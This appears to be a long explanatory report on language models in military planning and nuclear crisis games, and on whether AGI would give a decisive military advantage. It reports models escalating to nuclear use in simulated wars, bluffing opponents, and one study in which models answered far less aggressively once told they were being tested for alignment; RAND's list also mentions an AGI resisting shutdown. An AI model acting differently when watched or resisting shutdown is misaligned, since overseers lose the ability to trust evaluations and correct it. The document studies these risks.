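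Suppose a model is losing ground in a disputed province. It first assesses the situation and how far it can trust its opponent's statements, then predicts the opponent's next move. Finally, it announces what it intends to do and privately chooses what it will actually do, so it can bluff. Its 30 possible actions range from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides choose at the same time, so each has to anticipate the other. Occasionally the software replaces a chosen action with a more violent one, and only the side whose action was replaced knows it was an accident.

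At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the accident rule escalated an already extreme nuclear choice to all-out war. Eight of the 30 actions involved giving something up, and no model chose any of them, even when losing. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear threats and strikes.

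| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic nuclear attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 36% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 29% |

(The wins leave out games between two copies of the same model.)

GPT-5.2's behaviour changed the most when games had a deadline. Without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games and lost every game against another model, but with one it used them in every game and usually won. In one 12-turn standoff, Claude led by 3.98 points of territory on turn 11, when a lead of 5 would have won outright. Claude interpreted GPT-5.2's failure to follow up an earlier nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won. Payne notes that only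 particular scenarios had deadlines, so he cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario's story.

The scoring rule matters even more. After each turn, the software gave territory to whichever side had chosen the more escalatory action, and it gave more when the gap between the two actions was larger. A model that answered a nuclear strike with a diplomatic protest would therefore lose territory automatically. This rule partly built in the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn's view that the side more willing to escalate gains leverage. GPT-5.2's early defeats therefore can't confirm that view, though Payne reads them as support for it. In a real crisis, restraint might win over an ally or allow time to negotiate a deal, but Payne's software gave no territory for either. The rules did penalize escalation in some ways, since nuclear combat wore down both sides' forces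 and the game ended if both chose all-out war.

Payne also gave each leader a personality, and described the leader of the Soviet-like power as "unpredictable" with a high tolerance for risk. When Gemini wrote that its reputation for unpredictability was a tool, it was partly repeating the description it had been given. Payne replies that every model played both sides and kept its own style on each.

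That reply works better for the differences between models than for the overall level of violence. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, while two copies of Claude had used nuclear weapons by the fourth turn. Both games had the same rules, so the rules cannot explain the difference, though luck might explain some of it, since there was only one game of each kind. To judge whether the models were unusually violent, we would need to know what people do under the same rules, but Payne compares his models with history and theories of strategy, not with human players of his game.

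### The same questions, asked many times

Long war games are hard to repeat. An easier method is to describe a decision in a paragraph, offer a few options and record which one the model recommends. Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, have built two such tests with Scale AI, which also supplies planning software to the US military.

*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models from 2024 on 66,473 questions, created by putting different countries into 400 scenarios. In one scenario, a state has declared a border treaty void and must either accept that the matter is settled or send troops to occupy the disputed land. Qwen2 72B and Llama 3.1 8B recommended force most often, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were among the most restrained. The small Llama model chose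 force far more often than the larger one, so size or training made a large difference even within one family.

The list of options also affected the results. Gemini 1.5 Pro often recommended force when it had only two options, but mostly chose to threaten force when the researchers added that as a third. Its apparent aggression in the two-option version therefore came partly from having no milder way to act.

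The newer test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), covers only nuclear policy. Two specialists in international relations wrote its 151 scenarios about escalation, arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. Eight models answered every version of every question five times, with the options in random order, giving 380,560 responses. In the escalation scenarios, the models could recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force. They recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 8 per cent (ERNIE) to 23 per cent (GLM) of responses. Every model recommended actual nuclear use less than 2 per cent of the time.

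The most worrying result for anyone who wants an adviser is that the models often gave inconsistent answers. When a model was asked the same escalation question five times, all five answers matched on only 43 per cent of the questions. On 24 per cent, the same model gave at least one nuclear and one non-nuclear recommendation. Some of this variation comes from the researchers' settings, which added some randomness to the models' choice of words. A user could reduce the randomness to get steadier answers, but that might only hide how close the model had been to recommending something else. Consistency doesn't prove restraint either, because Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often.

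Advice also depended on which country asked for it. In the 2025 test, three models told the United States and Britain to use force in more than half of the two-option escalation questions, and no model did so for China, India or Russia. In the nuclear test, the United States received nuclear recommendations least often, about 10 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent for North Korea. The two results don't contradict each other, because the 2025 test was mostly about conventional force. They also don't prove bias, because a good adviser might advise Pakistan, which threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, differently from China, which has a policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

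GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 64 per cent of its games in Payne's study but recommended nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its answers on the nuclear benchmark. Part of the gap arises because a game gives a model many chances to use nuclear weapons. Suppose a model had a 2 per cent chance of using one on each turn, independently of the other turns. Over 16 turns, roughly the average length of Payne's games, the chance that it would do so at least once is 1 − 0.98^16, or about 28 per cent. That is still far below 64 per cent, and the rest of the gap probably comes from pressures that the games add, including an opponent who escalates, a visible loss of territory and sometimes a deadline.

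The multiple-choice format also probably made some models look more hostile to arms control than they were, because the main test forced them to choose between cooperating and not cooperating. When Jensen and colleagues repeated a sample of their nuclear questions with "None of the above" as an extra option, models chose it in 14 of 24 arms-control answers, and all 14 proposed cooperating on certain conditions. Unlike the narrow systems in the blockade example, these models could go beyond the listed options, although they mostly combined those options or attached conditions to them.

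### What changed after the first experiments

In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues published one of the first tests of this kind, *Escalation risks from language models in military and diplomatic decision-making*. Models ran several invented nations in a simulated world. According to a summary by Jensen and colleagues, most of the models escalated, some entered arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The escalations were sudden and followed no reliable pattern.

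The same year, in *Human vs. machine*, Max Lamparth and colleagues had models and national-security experts play the same fictional crisis between the United States and China, which included no nuclear options. According to Payne, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, were easily swayed by how the scenario was framed, and responded in much the same way whatever kind of opponent they faced. Jensen and colleagues say more cautiously that the experiment shows models "can be" more aggressive. The experiment is particularly valuable because neither Payne's games nor the two CSIS benchmarks include people facing the same choices.

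Later models seem to do better at telling their opponents apart. In Payne's open-ended games, Claude's predictions of its opponent's moves were off by an average of 85 points on a scale from −95 to 1,000. Claude described GPT-5.2 as a habitual bluffer, GPT-5.2 described Gemini as erratic, and both descriptions largely fitted how those models had played. The models also had recognisable strategies. Claude did what it had announced when little was at stake, but went further than announced in most of its more violent moves. This play looks more deliberate than the sudden jumps Rivera's team reported.

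Good descriptions did not always lead to good forecasts, though. In one deadline game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's record of empty threats might hide preparations for a real strike. It still predicted another empty threat, and GPT-5.2 destroyed Gemini's side. People make the same mistake, but it is serious in a system meant to warn a commander.

The experiments from 2024 and 2026 don't support a simple conclusion that models became calmer or more warlike, because they used different games, rules and options, and nobody has run the old and new models through the same long game. Instability clearly persisted, since it appears in the tests from both years.

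### How a model drafts a course of action

On a military staff, a model is more likely to draft plans than to choose between war and peace. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) note in *Stop Saying "AI"* that armed forces have used decision support systems since the 1970s, and such systems can generate, evaluate and rank courses of action. Early systems followed decision trees that experts wrote by hand. Systems built on language models can start from an ordinary written order. COA-GPT, a US Army planning system, used GPT-4 Turbo to generate courses of action quickly, according to *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

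A tool of this kind could help with the blockade in the previous section. The work would go roughly like this:

1. The staff enter the commander's intent, which is a short statement of the purpose and the limits. Here it might be to keep the island supplied for 90 days without firing first. They add the available ships, a map, the gas figures and the relevant military doctrine.
2. The model writes several candidate plans. One might rely on weekly escorted convoys, another on rationing with fewer convoys, and a third on inspections by a neutral country. Each plan says which unit does what, where and when.
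3. Software turns each plan into instructions for a simulation and plays it out. The simulation shows that under the convoy plan the island runs out of gas before the 90 days are over.
4. The staff give the model this result along with the commander's comments, and it revises the plan. It might combine the convoys with rationing.

The simulation is necessary because a language model builds a plan by continuing the text it is given. This doesn't guarantee that there is enough fuel or that two convoys aren't using the same berth. The simulation can catch such errors, but its prediction of whether the blockading navy will fire is still a guess.

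A poorly chosen measure of success can also distort the whole process. Li and colleagues warn that a system that maximises enemy casualties or captured territory may repeat old fallacies about winning by attrition. The Pentagon's computer of 1967 had a similar weakness. A better language model would not fix it, because the fault is in the goal people set.

Lists of plans influence the people who read them. Wood and colleagues mention framing effects and action bias, the tendency to prefer acting to waiting. If every plan listed for the blockade involves moving ships, a tired commander may not think of leaving them in port for three days while diplomats talk.

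Li and colleagues built 136 scenarios from conflicts since 1945, with country and place names removed, and asked nine models to plan for them. They used a rubric to score each plan on its choice of targets, use of resources, timing and protection of the force. Scores fell sharply in difficult terrain and when one side was much stronger. They also fell when the researchers withheld information or compressed the models to fit on small computers. Small models designed for such computers broke the laws of war at rates approaching 70 per cent, while the best commercial models mostly complied. Asking models to write out their reasoning before answering reduced the violations.

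These scenarios test tactics far more than strategy. For very large wars, the researchers chose one local engagement, such as the 1945 Handan campaign in the Chinese Civil War. A high score would show that a model is good at choosing targets and timing an attack, but not whether it can judge when a government should stop fighting.

### What staff officers found

Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, report on two US Army exercises from July 2025 in which officers used Donovan, a Scale AI product that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network.

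In the first case, a team in a war game about the Pacific asked Donovan for a plan as soon as the organisers allowed it. The plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The team noticed the problem half an hour into play, but one officer defended the plan by saying, "The machine said it was okay." The team corrected it late and nearly lost. Psychologists call this anchoring, when a first proposal constrains later thinking. A confident colonel can also anchor a team on a bad plan, and the exercise doesn't show whether Donovan's effect was stronger. The officer's remark does suggest that the plan had extra authority because it came from a machine.

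In the second case, student strategists worked out a US response to a Chinese cyberattack. Neither they nor Donovan mentioned Taiwan, which the instructor thought an obvious omission. Wilcox and Metcalf take this as evidence that the model could not reason abductively, which seems too strong. Taiwan comes up often in published writing about conflict between the United States and China, so induction from past text should have been enough to suggest it, and the students, who can reason abductively, missed it too. More likely, the scenario drew everyone's attention elsewhere and nobody asked the model what was missing. The students' final proposal was much less aggressive than Donovan's first recommendation, so they had not simply deferred to it.

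Wilcox and Metcalf call this evidence anecdotal, and GPT-4o was already an old model by 2026. They also mention experiments with staff officers from US Army Northern Command, in which language models were unreliable at calculating, reasoning about geography and remembering earlier material in long tasks. Planners can partly work around the first two weaknesses by connecting the model to a calculator and a mapping program.

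The most useful account of real planning comes from US Forces Japan, the headquarters for American forces in the country. *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not* (Denzel, 2026) describes how Marine Corps planner Christopher Denzel and other planners there used models to redesign the command's long-term campaign plan. His team worked mostly on classified networks with Claude Sonnet, through the Maven Smart System, and also tried Ask Sage, a service that offers several companies' models.

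The models greatly reduced the work of summarising guidance, drafting text and reworking a plan around a different idea. The command's mission was harder to handle because it combines military readiness, alliance management, policy implementation and diplomacy, each with different authorities and its own measure of success. When planners asked for a single framework, the models produced a series of tidy versions, each coherent only because it ranked one of the command's roles below another.

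The planners turned this into an advantage. Because a new framework took almost no effort to produce, they could generate several, see where each one broke down and ask why. They concluded that no single framework would fit and advised the commander to accept three separate roles, each with its own missions and priorities. He accepted their advice.

But Denzel also saw staffs treat a coherent AI recommendation as if it were a decision. A model asked for a balanced plan will supply balanced objectives and a complete list of tasks, which can hide that nobody has decided what to give up. If there are only enough ships for two of three objectives, a well-written paragraph about all three is worse than a rough note that drops one. He recommends that staffs give the commander several AI-generated versions with an analysis of where each fails.

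Denzel writes that AI "cannot rank what should prevail". Any current model will rank three objectives if a planner asks it to, but his point is that the data don't contain the right ranking, so someone with authority has to choose it and answer for the result. AGI might predict the consequences of each choice much better, which would be very valuable, but if he is right, a commander would still have to decide which losses to accept. His account is one planner's experience, without measured time savings or a comparison group. Still, it supports the case for AGI less than the list of the models' weaknesses might suggest, because more intelligence would not clearly solve the hardest part of the job.

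### Do METR's time horizons say anything about strategy?

Strategic plans take weeks or months, so it matters whether models can complete long tasks. The best-known measure of this is the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. A model with a four-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person four hours, and a larger share of shorter ones.

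METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, and METR estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

The values for the newest models are much less certain. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which cut recent models' values by up to 20 per cent. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR also needs to see it fail enough tasks, and the strongest models now fail few in the current set. In May METR described measurements above 16 hours as unreliable, so "at least 16 hours" could mean 17 hours or several days.

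Even a precise figure would be weak evidence of strategic ability, because the tasks are mainly in software. The model can usually test its work and try again, as in debugging, and no enemy changes the problem. The length of a task is also a poor guide to how hard a strategic decision is. A captain may have one minute to decide whether to fire on a patrol boat, while a logistics officer spends a week on a routine timetable. Long horizons do suggest that models can do more of a staff's sustained work, such as keeping a supply plan up to date through hundreds of changes, but they don't show that a model can judge what a campaign should achieve.

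### What a game or test can show

A model may also behave differently because it is being tested. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to act as a national leader deciding whether to start a full-scale war. He set the chance of success, public support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost each to high or low, which gave 32 versions of the decision. Each model rated its willingness to go to war from 0 to 100, ten times for each version.

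He then repeated everything with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" added at the start. Across 12,800 answers, average willingness to start the war fell from 20.7 to 7.3, and it fell for every model. The chance of success had originally had the largest effect on the ratings of 17 of the 20 models, but with the added sentence, civilian deaths had the largest effect for 12. This was mainly because the models gave less weight to success and public support. There was no clear general increase in the weight they gave to civilian deaths.

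A model learns from the extra sentence that it is in a test, but it also gets a hint about what kind of answer the user wants. Chupilkin's experiment cannot separate these two effects, and he does not claim that the models were deceiving anyone. Whichever effect is responsible, an official who read only the second set of results would have too favourable a picture of how the same model might answer an ordinary question about war.

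Tests can also make models look more violent than they would be as advisers, and Payne's games may have done so because their rules rewarded escalation. In a real headquarters, lawyers, commanders and ministers would review the model's recommendation, and they could ask for more information or telephone the other side. The model would also have different instructions, documents and software. Escalation in a game is a good reason to test the whole system, including the people, before anyone relies on it, but it doesn't show how likely the model would be to recommend a nuclear strike in real use.

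Good results need the same caution. Claude won all six of its open-ended games against other models, but winning meant gaining territory under Payne's rules. A government that gained territory in a real crisis but ruined an alliance and launched a nuclear strike would probably not call it a victory. Unlike in Go, the score in a strategy game reflects one person's theory of what matters, and a model can score very well even if that theory is wrong.

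The CSIS benchmarks avoid this problem by not scoring answers as right or wrong, but as a result they can't show which model gives the best advice. Jensen and colleagues want experts to answer the same nuclear scenarios, which would show whether people are any more consistent than the models. They also call for experiments on whether a model's tendencies change people's final decisions. For example, military staff teams could work through the same crisis, some with a model and some without, and outside experts could then compare their decisions without knowing which teams had used it.

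## Would the first state with AGI gain a decisive military advantage?

AGI would probably strengthen a state's armed forces. The case for building it first depends on a much stronger claim, that rivals could neither catch up nor defend themselves. People who believe this expect AGI to invent weapons and methods of attack faster than anyone could respond. Sceptics reply that even a brilliant attacker would face fortifications, shortages and nuclear retaliation. The two sides are often discussing different systems, since the boldest predictions are about superintelligence and the sceptics mostly discuss AGI.

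### How big a lead counts as decisive?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* gives his definition as a lead in technology and other areas large enough for "complete world domination", and notes that people who favour racing rarely use the term. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, writes instead of "robust military superiority", and Aschenbrenner of a decisive economic and military advantage.

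Robust superiority and world domination can be quite different situations. A navy that could sink any rival fleet would have robust superiority, but its government still could not dominate a country with nuclear missiles. World domination would require a way to stop those missiles and to keep every rival from catching up. In the dominance doctrine that Amadori and colleagues describe, the leading state could keep rivals from catching up by using threats or force to shut down all other AI programmes.

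### RAND's five problems

Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND drew up a list of security problems that AGI could create. Mitre presented it to a US Senate subcommittee in March 2025, in testimony titled *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*. The five are:

1. Wonder weapons: AGI might suddenly give its owner a weapon powerful enough to decide a war.
2. Systemic shifts: AGI might change what makes armed forces strong, and therefore which states are strong.
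3. Empowered non-experts: AGI might coach untrained people through the steps of making dangerous weapons, such as malware.
4. Artificial entities: an AGI might act outside human control and resist being turned off.
5. Instability: the race for AGI might lead frightened governments to build up arms or strike first, whether or not their fears are correct.

Mitre's example of a wonder weapon is a "splendid first cyber strike", in which an AGI that was extremely good at finding flaws in enemy networks would exploit them so thoroughly that the enemy could not launch a cyberattack in return. The phrase adapts a term from nuclear strategy for an attack that destroys an enemy's arsenal before it can be fired. But a country that lost its networks in a cyber strike might still have missiles to retaliate with.

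The systemic shifts could go in several directions. AGI might help armies find hidden missile launchers, or help them hide the launchers better. It might favour a few precise weapons or many cheap ones, and command from one headquarters or from many small units. A state that relies on a few expensive aircraft carriers could therefore be weakened by a shift towards many cheap weapons, even if it built AGI first. Mitre adds, citing the political scientist Michael Horowitz, that adopting a technology has historically mattered more than inventing it. For instance, Britain sent the first tanks into battle in 1916, but Germany used tanks to greater effect in 1940. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) also emphasises resilience and risk management over a single sprint.

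Of Mitre's five problems, only the wonder-weapon problem clearly favors the state that gets AGI first, and he presents all five as possibilities to plan for. In his spoken testimony, he called for the government to look for paths to a wonder weapon, but also to prepare for a Chinese breakthrough or a loss of control. He has also warned that easing one problem can worsen another, according to NSI's 2025 summary of a briefing he gave. For example, if the United States rushed to build a wonder weapon before China did, it could increase the risk of war.

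### Could a lead of months be enough?

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner makes the much stronger claim that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the US-led coalition's technological lead in the 1991 Gulf War. He expects superintelligence to do the work of billions of scientists and engineers, and to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. In the Gulf War, Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead, and it won the ground war in 100 hours. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

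If research moved ten times as fast as usual, a two-year lead would equal 20 years of normal progress, which is roughly the gap in the Gulf War. But a three-month lead would equal only two and a half years. So Aschenbrenner's claim that "mere months" could be decisive relies less on faster weapons research than on the dominance doctrine's runaway AI research, which could give the leader vastly superhuman systems while its rival was still near human level. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio writes in *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security* that some experts expect the step from AGI to superintelligence to take between a few months and a few years.

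The Gulf War comparison also leaves out manufacturing. The coalition had spent years building its guided bombs and night sights and training crews to use them, whereas a state that has just invented a new weapon still has to produce it. Aschenbrenner replies that robots would build factories and the factories would build more robots. But he allows up to a decade for the leader's economy to pull far ahead, much longer than a few months. He also admits that nobody knows how much friction would slow this expansion.

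Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Craig Mundie also expect AI to transform the balance of power, and Coleman's review of their book *Genesis*, *Artificial Intelligence, Hope, and the Human Spirit* (2025), describes their view that it could overturn global power structures. According to the political scientist Jon Lindsay's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025), their chapter on security assumes that AGI could out-think and out-fight people, so states would rush to be first. Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie warn that if states compete to reach one dominant intelligence, humanity will probably either lose control of the race or live under an unrestrained victor.

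Bengio warns that whoever controls the first superintelligence, whether a state, a company or an individual, might gain enough power to stop others from building their own. Amadori and colleagues point out that even a government that gained such an advantage might be unstable at home.

### The proposed routes to a decisive lead

Advocates suggest four main ways in which AGI or superintelligence could produce such a lead:

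- A disarming cyberattack would shut down an enemy's weapons, communications or means of retaliation.
- Better sensors and analysis would find the submarines and mobile launchers that carry hidden nuclear weapons.
- Automated research would produce better weapons, and make them more cheaply, than rivals could.
- Better command would allow an army to out-think its opponents and act before they could respond.

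AI developers take some of these possibilities seriously too. In a paper on international security, OpenAI lists faster scientific discovery and better planning in strategic competition as two of the AI capabilities that matter most to statecraft.

### Can a brilliant attacker outguess its opponent?

The most detailed reply is *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), by Alex Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania. Weisiger accepts that AGI would bring military advantages, but thinks people can easily overstate them. He first disputes the idea that a more intelligent commander would always win. Opponents in war learn to be unpredictable, he argues, so even a perfect intelligence would lose a significant part of the time. Game theorists call this kind of unpredictability a mixed strategy, in which a player chooses among several actions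 at random, with carefully chosen odds.

Suppose that an attacker can advance by a northern or a southern route, and the defender has one reserve force that can guard only one of them. Each side chooses without seeing what the other has done. The attacker's chances of success are as follows (the figures are invented):

| | Defender guards north | Defender guards south |
|---|---|---|
| Attack north | 30% | 90% |
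| Attack south | 70% | 20% |

If the defender always guards the north, the attacker can go south and win 70 per cent of the time. If it always guards the south, the attacker can go north and win 90 per cent of the time. The defender does better by choosing at random which side to guard. Let *q* be the probability that it guards the north. An attack then succeeds with probability 0.3*q* + 0.9(1 − *q*) = 0.9 − 0.6*q* in the north and 0.7*q* + 0.2(1 − *q*) = 0.2 + 0.5*q* in the south.

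The defender's best choice is the value of *q* that makes these two chances equal, since otherwise the attacker would take the better route. Setting them equal gives *q* = 7/11, and an attack by either route then succeeds about 52 per cent of the time. The attacker can guarantee the same 52 per cent chance of success by going north with probability 5/11.

More intelligence would not improve the attacker's odds, because even an AGI that knew the defender's odds exactly would win about 52 per cent of the time, whichever route it took. The defender doesn't need to be clever, since an officer could choose by drawing one of eleven slips of paper from a helmet, seven of them marked "north". An attacker that needed three breakthroughs in a row, each with the same odds, would get them only about one time in seven.

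Weisiger uses the German conquest of France in 1940 as a historical example. Germany deceived the Allies about where its main attack would come, and its army advanced through the Ardennes while French and British forces moved into the Low Countries. If the Allied generals had understood the plan sooner, they could have encircled the German army. Weisiger argues that an AGI might have identified the best plan available, but that plan would still have been a gamble. He also expects a new military AGI to have blind spots that a motivated enemy could exploit, as an amateur Go player did against the Go program KataGo.

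### How AGI could change the odds

The figure of 52 per cent holds only if the defender randomises properly, the attacker does not see the defender's choice, and the chances in the table stay the same. AGI could help an attacker undermine each of these conditions.

Real defenders are often predictable. A defender who guarded each route half the time, which might seem sensible, would give the attacker a 60 per cent chance of success in the north. One with a habit, such as always guarding the route attacked last, would do worse still. An AGI that studied years of exercises and past battles might notice patterns that the defender's officers had missed.

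Randomising doesn't help if the attacker can watch the reserve force move. If the attacker's AGI could always detect which route was guarded, using good satellites and sensors, the defender's best plan would be to guard the north every time, and the attacker would attack in the south and win 70 per cent of the time. This is one reason the contest between hiding and finding matters so much.

The last condition is the most important, because an inventive attacker can change the chances of success. Suppose an AGI designs a way to blind the defender's sensors, so that attacks on a guarded route succeed 60 per cent of the time in the north and 50 per cent in the south. If both sides again play optimally, the attacker wins 66 per cent of the time. A weapon the defender could not counter could raise that to nearly 100 per cent.

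This is closer to what Aschenbrenner has in mind, and the original game can't be used to refute it, because the attacker's options in that game are fixed. But new inventions can also help the defender. Weisiger expects advanced AI to make well-supplied defensive positions even harder to attack.

### Defences and supplies

Weisiger thinks that even an army with new weapons would still suffer heavy losses when breaching prepared defences. Modern firepower can destroy troops who gather in one place. Defenders spread out, hide, use several kinds of weapon together and give up territory to gain time. An AGI that could simulate such a battle accurately might find the attack with the fewest losses, but those losses could still include many lives and vehicles.

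Speed could help more, since a machine might coordinate an attack faster than human defenders could react. But Weisiger points to Ukraine, where each side has countered the other's drones with jamming and even simple netting. An effective new weapon also becomes an obvious target. An army using AGI would therefore need constant replacements, and their supply would limit how fast it could advance. If it lost 200 robotic vehicles a day and built 50, a reserve of 6,000 would last 40 days, however quickly it made decisions.

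He concedes that AGI would widen the gap between advanced armies and badly prepared ones. It would give a smaller advantage over another advanced army, partly because AI well short of AGI would provide many of the benefits of speed. Advocates of the security case worry most about China, which also builds strong AI. The first state with AGI would therefore probably be fighting an army that already used good general-purpose models.

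Weisiger finds it more plausible that AGI would far outperform people in cyberattack than in any other area, but he doubts that such attacks could leave an enemy defenceless. Russia had every reason to use its full cyber arsenal against Ukraine, but it did not disable Ukrainian society. Operators also keep some critical systems physically separate from outside networks (air-gapped), and he says that an AGI would have no reliable way around this.

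Air gaps sometimes fail. The Stuxnet worm damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant whose control systems had no internet connection, probably after someone carried it in on a portable drive. But a disarming attack would need to get into nearly every important system before the defenders noticed, which is much harder than sabotaging one plant over several months. AI is quickly getting better at hacking, but it would have to improve a great deal to make such an attack reliable.

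### Could AGI disarm a nuclear power?

Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would probably let its owner destroy a rival's nuclear deterrent. Better sensors could locate submarines and mobile launchers, mouse-sized drones could sabotage weapons behind enemy lines, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. LawAI, a legal research institute, points out in a commentary on his argument that if this happened, the first nuclear-armed state with AGI could become the only nuclear-armed state and demand tribute from the rest.

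Weisiger replies that hiding nuclear weapons is easier than finding them, launching them is easier than stopping them, and even one successful strike could do intolerable damage. He finds it almost impossible to imagine rational leaders attempting a disarming attack under those conditions. But he assumes that hiding will stay easier than finding, which Aschenbrenner disputes.

Even a very good missile defence might not be good enough. Suppose a rival has 200 warheads and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of stopping each one, independently of the others. On average two will get through, and the chance of stopping them all is 0.99^200, or about 13 per cent. At 99.9 per cent per warhead, the chance of stopping them all would still be only about 82 per cent.

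Aschenbrenner cites Iran's 2024 attack on Israel, in which defenders reportedly stopped 99 per cent of 300 missiles. That was impressive against conventional weapons, but if the three that got through had been nuclear, the result would have been a catastrophe. In practice, the risks from individual warheads would also be correlated, because a single undetected submarine could launch many of them and one successful attack on a command system might stop many launches.

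Submarines are especially hard to find. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the security researcher Sam Winter-Levy says that a search would have to cover tens of millions of square miles of ocean. Seawater also blocks most electromagnetic signals, which makes radar much less useful than it is against ships or aircraft, so searchers depend largely on sound.

AI could also help the hiders. War on the Rocks describes "fog of war machines", automated systems that plan deceptions. For instance, a country could make its real radio signals look partly fake, so that an enemy could not learn to tell them from false ones. ScienceBlog's *The next war will be won by whoever has the most expendable robots* reports that RAND researchers imagine such systems directing large numbers of autonomous decoys. Amadori and colleagues include fog-of-war machines among the capabilities that could give the leading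 state an advantage, but a weaker state could use the same technology to protect its launchers.

Hacking the weapons themselves may also be difficult. LawAI notes that the first atomic bombs contained no computing equipment and that the systems for using nuclear weapons are still relatively simple. It is unsure whether these systems would withstand an AGI. That uncertainty seems reasonable, since an attacker might instead target the communications that carry a launch order.

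The economic argument is clearest for missile defence. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* suggests that by the mid-2030s, AI-assisted research could cut the cost of military hardware to a tenth. The version on AI Frontiers gives an example in which a nuclear missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, so the defender must spend ten dollars for each extra dollar the attacker spends on missiles. It argues that AI could reverse this ratio.

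With those figures, however, a tenfold cut would only make the interceptor as cheap as the missile. To win, the leader would need a larger saving or a much bigger budget than its rival. The rival could also use its own AI to make missiles more cheaply, or add inexpensive decoys to use up the interceptors. The article identifies a real way deterrence could weaken, but its numbers don't show that a lead in AI would be enough.

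A state might act on its fears long before anyone could disarm it. An earlier RAND paper, based on workshops with experts in AI and nuclear security, concluded that beliefs about what AI can do matter at least as much for nuclear strategy as what it can actually do. If a government thought its rival would soon be able to find its submarines, it might build more missiles, put its forces on higher alert or try to sabotage the rival's AI programme. Weisiger agrees that exaggerated claims could be dangerous in this way, even though he expects the actual first-mover advantage to be fairly small.

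### Would victory achieve the state's aims?

A state can win a war and still not get what it wanted. Weisiger observes that a lack of military power was not why the United States failed to impose its preferred governments on Afghanistan and Iraq. In the Gulf War, the coalition achieved its main aim of freeing Kuwait, but Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another twelve years. Nuclear powers have often struggled against countries without nuclear weapons, so even a nuclear monopoly might not settle ordinary disputes.

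An AGI might try to solve this problem with propaganda. Weisiger doubts that any message, however well designed, could persuade soldiers or citizens to act against their core interests. He adds that people who suspected a message came from an enemy's AGI might resist more fiercely, even if the message was true.

His argument applies best to states that want to govern a defeated population or win its cooperation. A state that only wanted to destroy its rival's AI programme, or one willing to use extreme violence, would need much less from the people it had defeated. Political resistance would make world domination harder, but it would not protect a weaker state from a devastating attack.

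### Lindsay's objections

Lindsay thinks talk of a decisive advantage rests on a mistaken idea of what machines can do. Like Johnson, he uses the OODA loop to describe military decisions. Sensors can observe, automated weapons can act, and AI can make predictions from incomplete data. But the whole cycle is guided by judgement, which involves values, goals and preferences. He argues that machines do not care about anything, so judgement will remain a human job, and an automated army will depend on people even more than before.

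This is a good objection to handing over command, and it resembles Denzel's point that a commander has to choose which losses to accept. It applies much less to the other routes. A government could supply the goal and use AGI to find flaws in enemy networks or design a better missile, even if the AGI did not care who won.

Lindsay also thinks people have reasons to exaggerate. AI companies need investors for enormous data centres, and he notes that safety rules could protect the largest companies from new competitors. Defence contractors and military purchasing offices benefit when officials fear that China or Russia will win the race. Individual advocates have interests too; Axios reported, for example, that Aschenbrenner founded an investment firm focused on AGI.

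Such interests are a good reason to check a forecast carefully, especially when it depends on trends that someone has chosen to extend, but they do not show that it is false. A person who sincerely believed that AGI was coming would probably invest in it too, so the investment alone doesn't show whether a forecast is sincere or salesmanship.

He also says that *Genesis* contradicts itself by predicting both that leaders will not be able to trust their best intelligence and that machines will kill with very little uncertainty. These predictions are compatible, because a missile could hit exactly where its operators aimed it even if an enemy had deceived them about what was there.

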